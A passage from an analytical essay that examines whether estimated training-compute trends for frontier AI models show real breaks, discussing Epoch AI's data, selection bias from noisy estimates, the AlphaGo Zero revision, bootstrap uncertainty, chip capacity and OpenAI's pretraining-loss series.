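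Many of the estimates near the top-ten threshold are too close together for their order to mean much. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models, the seventh-largest estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the fifteenth is 2.1 × 10²⁵. They differ by a factor of 1.8, which is less than the average error of 2.2x for values imputed from benchmark scores. The tenth-largest estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁵. A new model that really took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about a one in five chance of an estimate above that threshold if its error followed Epoch's "Confident" grade, and about one in three under the "Likely" grade. If it entered the top ten this way, the chart would show at least 1.8 times its true compute. An equally large underestimate would only keep the model out of the top ten, so it couldn't offset an overestimate for another model.

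How large the resulting bias is depends on the spread of the errors compared with the spread of the true values. If both follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, with standard deviations s for the errors and σ for the true values, then a model whose estimate is D orders of magnitude above average is too high by an expected

D × s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, if a model appears to have used ten times the average compute, its compute is overestimated by a factor of 1.8. With s = 0.6, the factor is 3.9.

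This bias affects some estimation methods more than others. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* (Wu, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for environmental health researchers, distinguishes two kinds of random error. In classical error, measurements scatter around the true value. In Berkson error, the researcher assigns everyone in a group the same typical value, and the true values scatter around it. Inferring compute from noisy test scores produces error closer to the classical kind, and ranking by such estimates favours the ones that are too high. Assuming 40% utilization for every training run produces mainly Berkson error. If 40% is typical, the runs with the highest estimates are as likely to have had utilization below 40% as above it, so ranking them creates no bias from the utilization assumption.

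A constant selection bias would raise the whole frontier by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But errors for the largest models have grown since developers stopped publishing their compute. If ranking models by estimated compute barely inflated the frontier before 2023 but inflated it by 1.8x afterwards, it would add a step of about a quarter of an order of magnitude. That step would affect growth rates and break dates in the same way as any other shared error. Omitting models that have no estimate lowers the frontier instead, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

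Epoch AI tested frontier groups of every size from 5 to 20 models and found growth rates between 5.15x and 5.44x for 2010 to May 2024, so its choice of ten made little difference. The test can't show whether errors in the compute estimates affected which models were selected, because all 16 group sizes use the same estimates. A growth rate over 14 years is also insensitive to recent values.

The smallest possible frontier group contains only models that set a compute record when they were released. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues caution against fitting trends to such models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), because outliers are likely to dominate the result. An overestimate also distorts this group more than it would a group of ten, because it can exclude every later record-setting model until one exceeds the inflated value.

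AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go, came close to doing this. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, though it came out more than two years later. That implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 300 times less. At the older value, AlphaGo Zero used about 30 times as much compute as any other model on the current list up to its release in October 2017. At the newer value, it ranks fifth. The revision may reflect a change in what Epoch counts, because most of the compute went into simulating games to generate training data. DeepMind had described the system in a research paper, so large revisions aren't limited to closed models.

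### What bootstrap intervals include

The usual bootstrap reuses the same compute values in every resample, so its intervals reflect independent errors but miss errors shared across models. To see how misleading this can be in the 12-model example, suppose that models typically lie 0.35 orders of magnitude from the trend, that true growth is 4.5x a year, and that the estimates for the later half are all double the true values. The approximate 90% intervals are as follows.

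| Number of models over six years | Fitted growth rate | 90% interval | Contains the true 4.5x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.3x | 4.3x to 6.5x | Yes |
| 48 | 5.3x | 4.8x to 6.0x | No |

Quadrupling the number of models leaves the error in the growth rate unchanged but narrows the confidence interval enough to exclude the true rate. An error that grows steadily over time is even harder to notice, because it changes the slope of the fitted line without adding scatter.

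In each of their 1,000 bootstrap samples, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found between two ways of estimating compute for the same models. The range was reasonable in 2022, when most large models came with published details, but it is narrower than the error range for even Epoch's highest current confidence grade. Because the factors are independent, they typically change the average across ten models by only about 13%. The procedure adds random error to estimates that already contain some, so the intervals are slightly too wide for independent errors and still leave out errors shared across models.

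Analysts can also understate the uncertainty in growth rates, Muggeo warns, if they choose a break date first and then calculate the rates as if that date were certain. Epoch's bootstrap avoids this problem because it searches for the break again in every sample.

### A simulation that includes shared errors

Radiation researchers have a method for this situation, because they often have to reconstruct the doses that thousands of people received, using facts about each person and assumptions that apply to whole groups. The two-dimensional Monte Carlo method that Wu and colleagues describe generates many complete sets of possible doses. For each set, it first draws one value per shared assumption and then draws the individual values person by person.

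*Impact of Uncertainties in Exposure Assessment on Thyroid Cancer Risk* applied a similar procedure to 11,732 people in Belarus who were exposed to Chernobyl fallout as children or adolescents. It generated 1,000 sets of thyroid doses. Each set used the same value of a shared assumption for everyone it applied to, so their errors were correlated.

Correcting for such errors can change results greatly, in either direction. In a 2015 study of thyroid nodules by Land and colleagues, the correction cut the estimated risk from external radiation by 64% and roughly quadrupled the estimate for internal radiation. Most of the other studies that Wu and colleagues review found smaller changes.

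For training compute, the equivalent procedure would be:

1. Draw one value for each shared assumption, such as typical utilization on a given chip, the accuracy of the leaked account of GPT-4, and how much more efficient closed models are than the reference models. Efficiency needs a second draw for its yearly rate of improvement, so that the error can grow over time.
2. Apply each of these values to every model that depends on it. If the draw doubles GPT-4's compute, for example, the estimate for Inflection-2.5 has to double as well.
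3. Draw a separate error for each model. The shared and separate errors together should match the model's error bar. If the total standard deviation is 0.29 orders of magnitude and the shared part is 0.20, the separate part is √(0.29² − 0.20²) = 0.21.
4. Discard or redraw any value that contradicts a firm statement by the developer, such as Anthropic's that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.
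5. Draw values from a wide range for large models that have no estimate, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
6. Rank all the models again by their new values, including those outside the original top ten, and select the frontier models as of each release date.
7. Resample that list as in an ordinary bootstrap, then fit the straight, kinked and jumping lines. Record which has the best BIC score, along with its growth rates and break date.
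8. Repeat the whole procedure at least 1,000 times.

The results would include the share of runs in which a bent line beats a straight one, and a range of break dates that reflects errors in the estimates as well as the choice of models. In step 3, the draws have to represent possible true values given each estimate. For methods with mostly classical error, the highest estimates should first be lowered by the amount that selection is likely to have added, or every run will have the same bias.

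In the three-model example, if we hold GPT-3's estimate fixed and give the GPT-4 and Grok-3 estimates independent errors with a 90% interval of ±3x, growth is faster after GPT-4 than before it about 55% of the time. The ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one has a 90% interval of 0.35 to 3.3, so the three points contain almost no information about whether growth changed.

Now suppose that the two estimates share their entire error, perhaps because both assume the same utilization. The error then cancels out of the growth rate between them and affects only the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The interval for the ratio narrows to between 0.73 and 1.6. Shared errors can therefore make a comparison more reliable when they affect both of the estimates being compared. They distort comparisons between affected and unaffected models the most, so step 2 has to specify which models rely on which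 assumption.

An analyst should also run the procedure on artificial data with constant growth and no break. Searching many possible dates for the best break makes it easy to find one by chance. Muggeo notes that ordinary significance tests detect a nonexistent break about three to five times as often as they should. Adding realistic shared errors to the artificial data would show how many more false breaks those errors cause, and whether these cluster around 2023, when the estimation method changed for many of the largest models.

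## Which published breaks depend on estimated models?

The best-supported break is a slowdown among frontier models around 2018, five years before GPT-4. The evidence for it depends more on two Go-playing programs than on closed models. Claims about later breaks depend increasingly on a few closed models.

### The slowdown around 2018

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted lines with a change in slope to frontier models, once with and once without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017.

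| AlphaGo systems | Fit | BIC advantage over a straight line | Yearly growth after the break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kink | 38 points | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| Included | Jump | 44 points | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |
| Excluded | Kink | 21 points | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
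| Excluded | Jump | 19 points | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |

Both kinds of bent line beat the straight one in every bootstrap sample, with or without the two programs. Epoch prefers the version without them and summarizes the result as a slowdown to 4.2x a year after 2018. It is much less sure of the date, with an interval of almost three years for the kink and almost six for the jump. Epoch describes the range from October 2016 to August 2019 as an 80% interval in its text but as a 90% interval in its table. If the text is right, the 90% interval is wider still.

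Including the Go programs lowers estimated recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x, but only if the trend is fitted with a kink. For the full list, a fit with a jump has a better BIC score and gives 4.4x, compared with 4.2x for the best-scoring fit without the Go programs. The jump presumably gives a higher estimate than the kink because the line can drop after two very high points in 2017, while a kinked line has to flatten to fit them.

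Closed models have little influence on this break, because only the last 14 months of the data come after GPT-4's release. Suppose 40 frontier models are spaced evenly between January 2018 and May 2024. Tripling the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the two largest models in the analysis, would raise growth after the break from 4.2x to 4.3x. Tripling every estimate from GPT-4 onwards would raise it to about 4.8x, still well below the 6.9x that Epoch found for frontier models released before June 2020.

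Published compute totals also suggest a slowdown. If the training compute of the largest model had grown 6.9x a year from GPT-3, it would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2022. Google's PaLM, which came out that month, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter as much.

The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues, who had already found slower growth among large models in data up to February 2022, suggested a chip shortage, engineering difficulties and limited budgets as possible causes. They also suggested that companies might not have disclosed some large models, in which case part of the slowdown would be an artefact of missing data even before GPT-4.

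### How two Go programs changed the trend

Epoch AI described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any predecessor. DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero's total. One early figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the source of the operation-counting and hardware methods. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilization for the hardware method and aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. It put AlphaGo Zero about 300,000 times above AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies

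300,000 × 5 × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepMind did not say how many machines played the practice games that used most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, so *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) infers the number from the games and moves.

Analysts have used AlphaGo Zero as evidence for both very fast growth and a stall. OpenAI found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (11.5x a year), and AlphaGo Zero's high value near the end of the data made that trend line steeper. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov started from the same high point and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before.

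Epoch's current value for AlphaGo Zero is over 300 times lower, which removes most of that stall. The largest model up to October 2017 would then have used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 45 times as much, so the record grew roughly 4x a year in between. If Epoch's revision comes from leaving out the practice games, the stall depends on whether those games are counted, not on what DeepMind kept secret.

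Sevilla and colleagues saw a similar effect among models that set a compute record. Removing the two Go programs increased the number of record-setting models since 2016 from seven to nine, because some later models had not exceeded the programs' compute. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, almost the same as the 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016. (Their text gives a doubling time of about a year with the programs included, which doesn't match the 8.5 months in their table.) Excluding the Go programs therefore removed nearly all of the slowdown in this small group, but a slowdown remained in Epoch's larger top-ten group.

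*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) also found a slowdown, which Epoch dates to around 2017. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used Epoch's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

Lohn's selection rule gives a single outlier a lot of influence. If AlphaGo Zero used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a new model needs 2 × 10²² to appear on the chart, so from late 2017 the chart would show only models close to AlphaGo Zero's level. With the current estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the threshold would be about 7 × 10²⁰. He doesn't mention excluding the Go programs, so they may account for much of the 32 points.

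GPT-4 matters less to his result because it came out only eight months before he retrieved the data. He estimated its compute at 1.4 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on a cost of $100 million and Amazon's prices for A100 chips. He used this estimate to discuss costs and model size, but the trend chart uses Epoch's figures.

Lohn also pointed out that the wait between GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Measuring these waits requires no compute estimates, but they are weak evidence on compute growth because a longer wait can end in a larger increase.

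### Language models around 2020

The ten largest language models show a later slowdown. Fitting a single line to June 2017 through May 2024, Epoch AI found that their training compute grew about 10x a year. A line with a kink fits better by 15 BIC points. It puts the kink in June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021) and growth afterwards at 5.0x a year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x). If the fit also allows a jump, the break stays in June 2020, but growth afterwards is 6.7x a year.

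Epoch's explanation is that language models started far below the largest AI systems in training compute, grew quickly until they caught up around the time of GPT-3, and then slowed. If so, the break reflects how language models compared with other AI systems and doesn't mean that the frontier itself slowed in 2020.

The later segment lasts only four years and includes GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so estimates for closed models can affect it more than they can affect the 2018 slowdown. The table shows how the later growth rate changes, assuming the segment has 25 evenly spaced models.

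| Change to the estimates | Growth after June 2020 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0x |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra tripled | 5.4x |
| Every model from GPT-4 onwards tripled | 7.0x |
| Every model from GPT-4 onwards divided by three | 3.6x |

A threefold shared error would thus move the growth rate across most of Epoch's published interval, but it wouldn't remove the slowdown. For the overall rate to be 10x with 5.0x after the kink, growth before it must have been about 28x. At those rates, tripling all the estimates from GPT-4 onwards would move the kink only about three months earlier. The break depends on models such as GPT-3, whose developers published their compute or enough detail to calculate it. The closed models mainly affect the estimated growth rate after the break.

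### Breaks near the end of the 2024 data

Evidence for any break after 2020 was much weaker. For example, the growth estimate for notable models since February 2022 had a wide interval, from 1.5x to 11.8x.

For all notable language models, the best-fitting jump came in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. But its BIC score was 12 points worse than the straight line's, and the straight line was preferred in 65% of the bootstrap samples. The fitted growth rate after the jump was 71x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. At 71x, typical training compute would have increased about 600-fold in the 18 months to May 2024.

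The interval for the date of this jump extends to November 2023, only half a year before the data end. In some samples, the fitted date apparently left few more than the required ten models after the jump, so the later slope was based on several months of releases that ranged from small to very large. More accurate compute estimates wouldn't have narrowed the interval much, because notable models differ so widely in size. Without the ten-model rule, the intervals would probably have been even wider.

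Epoch also tested whether Gemini 1.0 Ultra marked an acceleration at Google. A line with a jump scored 34 BIC points better than a straight line, but the jump was in January 2018, nearly six years before Gemini. Growth after that date was 3.5x a year with a kinked fit and 5.2x with a jump, compared with 4.9x for a single line, so whether Google appears to have slowed down or sped up depends on the fit.

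Epoch then used cross-validation, which fits each line to nine-tenths of the models and measures how well it predicts the rest. The straight line did slightly better than both alternatives, so Epoch kept it. AlphaGo Zero may have produced the January 2018 date, since DeepMind published it three months earlier and Epoch's Google list includes DeepMind's models. Raising Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 5 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would add only 0.2 orders of magnitude to one point in a series that goes back to 2012.

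### Has growth stalled since GPT-4?

By late 2025, headlines had declared that scaling was dead, and GPT-4.5's poor reception and GPT-5's smaller size seemed to confirm it, as Transformer reported. Epoch, however, still estimated that training compute was growing about 5x a year.

In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold increase over two and a half years is 1.6x a year. This is compatible with Epoch's growth rate of 5x a year, which describes the models with the most compute, because those are not always the best performers.

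The next table measures growth from GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to one later model at a time.

| Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵, from its cost | 1.3x |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10²⁵, from price, speed and assumed data | 1.4x |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, Epoch's listed value | 1.8x |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶, from its likely cluster | 2.4x to 5.4x |
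| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶, from xAI's statements | 3.9x |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶, from xAI's statements | 4.9x |

The date of OpenAI's trend break depends heavily on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. With the listed estimate, the training compute of OpenAI's largest known model grew only threefold in two years, which looks like a stall. With an estimate at the top of the cluster-based range, the old trend continued until February 2025 and broke only with GPT-5.

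Epoch's later writing on GPT-4.5 fits the higher compute estimates better. Its September 2025 article uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for the model's pretraining, and in a note Epoch expects the training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which was about $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶. The listed 6.4 × 10²⁵ is probably too low, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of a slowdown at OpenAI between 2023 and early 2025.

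The case for continued growth relies mostly on xAI. Without Grok-3, the two highest values on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which Epoch labels speculative, and the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. Outside estimates for xAI also vary. Transformer mentions suggestions, which it calls dubious, that the company had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other estimates closer to 10²⁶. If these refer to Grok 4, training compute since GPT-4 grew 5.3x a year by the higher estimate or 2.0x by the lower.

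Some observers call the slow period a pause. According to Transformer, they argue that companies lacked the chips for much larger runs and had found cheaper gains in reasoning techniques. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Even if a developer released such a model in January 2027, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.8x a year. By most definitions, that would be a break in the trend regardless of later growth.

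### What 5x a year since 2020 can hide

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a growth rate of 5x a year since 2020 for language models that were among the five largest when they came out. Another Epoch AI summary puts the 90% interval at 4x to 6x.

The trend among these models has also risen about 10,000-fold, according to the dashboard. At 5x a year, that rise would take 5.7 years, so a line that began in early 2020 would end around late 2025. If the line extended to November 2026, the same rise would mean growth of only 3.8x a year. The line most likely stops near the last large models with compute estimates, such as Grok 4. In that case, the 5x figure contains little or no information about 2026.

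A single rate for the whole period can also conceal a break. Suppose models are evenly spaced from January 2020 to September 2025, and growth was 7x a year until GPT-4's release and 3x a year afterwards. A straight line fitted to all the models gives 4.95x a year. An analyst who reported 5x a year would be right about the average but would miss a large slowdown in the middle of the period.

An error in GPT-4.5's estimated compute barely changes the same fit. With 40 models over that period, raising the estimate from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the middle of the cluster-based range, changes overall growth from 5.0x to 5.1x. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 alone, the same revision doubles the growth rate, from 1.8x to 3.6x. The long trend is robust to individual errors partly because it is a weak measure of growth over the last two years.

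Growth in training compute may soon slow again. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and it estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers could reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Because that change is small, a twofold error shared by the later estimates would move its apparent date by about two years.

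Tech Jacks Solutions' trade briefing *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) is not evidence of a break. It attributes to Epoch a rise in growth from 3.8x a year before 2023 to about 44x a year since, but it states that it has no working link to a source, and Epoch's own published figures contradict it. Starting from GPT-4, three years of 44x annual growth would multiply compute 85,000-fold, to almost 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, so the 44x figure may be missing a decimal point.

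### Frontier models without a number

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes eight models without compute figures, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, three video generators and better-known reasoning models. Epoch placed them above 10²⁵ FLOP because of their performance and the hardware available to their developers. It named 22 more models that might also exceed the threshold.

Epoch's September 2025 article gives a rough upper limit for o3's training compute of three times GPT-4's, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the maximum of 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP implied by Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending, which assumed that GPT-4o took up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that reasoning training added up to 30%. If the limit is right, adding o3 would strengthen the impression that the training compute of OpenAI's best models had grown slowly.

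Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute is even less certain. Epoch says only that its base model was probably at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose imputed compute is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Google would have released a flagship trained with less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out 15 months earlier. If it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Google's training compute would have grown 5.9x a year, and xAI would not have been the only company at the compute frontier. Epoch's published reasoning rules out neither value.

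A few missing models could change the frontier noticeably. The five largest training compute values on the mid-2025 list have a geometric mean, or average on the logarithmic scale, of about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top five would not change. If each had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would replace three of the five and raise the mean to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over the period since GPT-4, that increase is enough to raise a growth rate of 3x a year to about 4.2x.

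The gaps also make forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth and expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models stayed below that level, so the forecast looks high, but confirming the count would require figures that most developers haven't published.

### Results for different sizes of frontier group

One argument for the 2018 slowdown is that it doesn't depend on how a frontier model is defined. Epoch AI tested all 16 group sizes from the top 5 to the top 20 models, and for each size a line with a jump scored better than a straight line in every bootstrap sample, by 38 to 53 BIC points. In a later analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch AI compared the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant differences. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead also made little difference to its estimate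 of 4.2x a year.

This is good evidence that Epoch didn't get its result by picking a convenient cutoff, but it is little help in judging how much the result depends on the Go programs. Epoch seems to have kept both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in this test. For the top ten, the jump's advantage was 40 points, close to the 44 Epoch found with the two programs and about twice the 19 it found without them. They had more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, so they would be in every group from the top 5 to the top 20, and changing the group size could not remove them.

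All 16 fits use the same compute estimates and omit the same models. If outsiders consistently underestimate the training compute of closed models, recent growth will look too slow in every group. Epoch didn't publish a break date for each group size, so the test is better evidence that growth slowed than of when it slowed.

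## Can a break be dated without guessing closed models' compute?

Without guessing closed models' compute, an analyst can date a break only indirectly, using published compute totals alone, chip sales and data-centre capacity, the labs' own measurements of pretraining loss, or indices of model capability. All of these series can break, but not necessarily at the same time as training compute.

### Models with published details

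GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B were among the largest models of their time, and their developers published their training compute, so comparing them doesn't require estimates based on leaks or test scores. Compute grew 3.1x a year from GPT-3 to PaLM and 3.3x a year from PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B. Growth in this short series was therefore steady from May 2020 to July 2024.

Compute among the disclosed models also probably grew more slowly than at the frontier. If the usual estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are right, the trend line through the disclosed models reaches GPT-4's compute ten months after GPT-4 came out, and Grok-3's compute 19 months after Grok-3 did. A constant lag would only delay the apparent date of a break. A steadily lengthening lag lowers the measured growth rate, and a sudden change in the lag produces a kink even if the frontier is growing steadily. Correcting for the lag requires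 knowing the frontier models' compute, which is undisclosed.

Capability scores can't supply the correction. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to match the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months later. The first to match o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, seven months later. The scores have wide margins of error, but they suggest that open models were catching up in capability while disclosed compute, by the estimates above, was falling further behind. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months.

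Open weights don't guarantee a compute figure. Anyone can count the parameters of Mistral Large 2, but Epoch had to estimate its compute from benchmark scores and hardware. Some fully documented models are too small to help date a break. Apertus, from 2025, used less than a fifth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Chips and data centres

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the rate was roughly 6x during the surge of 2023. They also mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

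This is a large break, but developers train on all the chips they have, not just the newest. Suppose new capacity had long grown 6x a year, then abruptly slowed to 2.5x. Total capacity would grow 3.9x in the first year after the change, 2.9x in the second and 2.6x in the third. A sharp break in sales would therefore lead to a gradual slowdown in the growth of chips available for training. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022.

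Total capacity only sets an upper limit on the compute a training run could use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 400,000 H100s could perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. GPT-5's estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 4% of that. OpenAI could therefore have trained a model with ten times as much compute on the chips it already had. It could also have quadrupled its capacity without increasing the compute it used to train its largest model.

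Labs' compute can also grow faster than the chip industry's output for years if they take a larger share of that output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half. In its illustration, two leading labs start with a combined 20% and grow 4x a year while world capacity grows 3x. They would hold about 80% after five years, and chip production would not closely limit their growth until then. Labs can also gain capacity without new chip sales. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

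OpenAI's capacity grew about 4x a year through 2025, close to the 4x to 5x that Epoch AI gives for frontier training compute. The similarity supports the estimated long-term rate, but it can't be used to date a break, because a lab can change the share of chips it devotes to its largest run at any time. Spending data have the same limitation. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, but those totals include spending on experiments and on serving users.

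### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes from inside the labs, so outsiders don't have to estimate it. To calculate it, a developer gives the base model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

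log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 1.07. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a kinked line to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They left out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose at a rate of about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

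The change is so large that small errors shift its date only slightly. If every value after the break were wrong by 0.02, the break would move by 0.02 ÷ (0.156 − 0.022) = 0.15 years, or less than two months. The size of the acceleration is less certain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Epoch requires at least ten models on each side of a break, which would have excluded a break at any date among these 13 models.

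The measurement may also have changed. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer made longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, and later models would look slightly worse than they were. That would flatten the trend before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. According to the same post, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this but can't rule it out because the test sample is small.

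### Delayed scaling at one lab

Even a real break in OpenAI's loss may be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information about OpenAI largely explains the jump. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined those improvements with chips it had not been using for large runs, and trained several bigger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on.

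The loss data fit this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Spreading the fitted decline evenly from February 2024 to November 2026 gives a rate of 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate instead of seven times. The earlier rate is also partly a result of the delay, so the underlying acceleration could be even smaller.

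OpenAI also had enough chips to increase training compute suddenly. With its capacity at the end of 2025, it could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, roughly 100 times the estimated total used to train GPT-5. A jump in pretraining compute could therefore explain much of the break, but so could better algorithms.

### Why loss can't separate compute from better methods

A common formula for pretraining loss is

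L = E + A ÷ (q × C)^α

where L is the loss, E is a minimum that no model can beat, C is pretraining compute, and q is how efficiently the developer's methods and data use that compute. A and α are constants. Compute and efficiency appear only as a product, so the loss alone can't tell an analyst which of them changed.

If α is 0.05, for example, reducing the gap between L and E by 10% requires q × C to increase 8.2-fold. A developer could use 8.2 times as much compute with the same methods, or twice as much compute with methods 4.1 times as efficient. Both options would give the same loss, but the second would use only about a quarter as much compute. This is why Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

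Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute when they control the compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Those figures may not hold for frontier models, which use millions of times more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models. These might be 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP as models that use all their parameters for every token, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such a gain depends on both the method and the amount of compute, so an analyst can't assign it entirely to either.

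Patel and Han judged their models by benchmark scores instead of loss, because loss on a fixed text also depends on how closely the training data resemble it. The same problem affects OpenAI's series. A developer that puts more code in its training data will probably lower its loss on code, even without more compute or a better algorithm.

### Anthropic's loss curve

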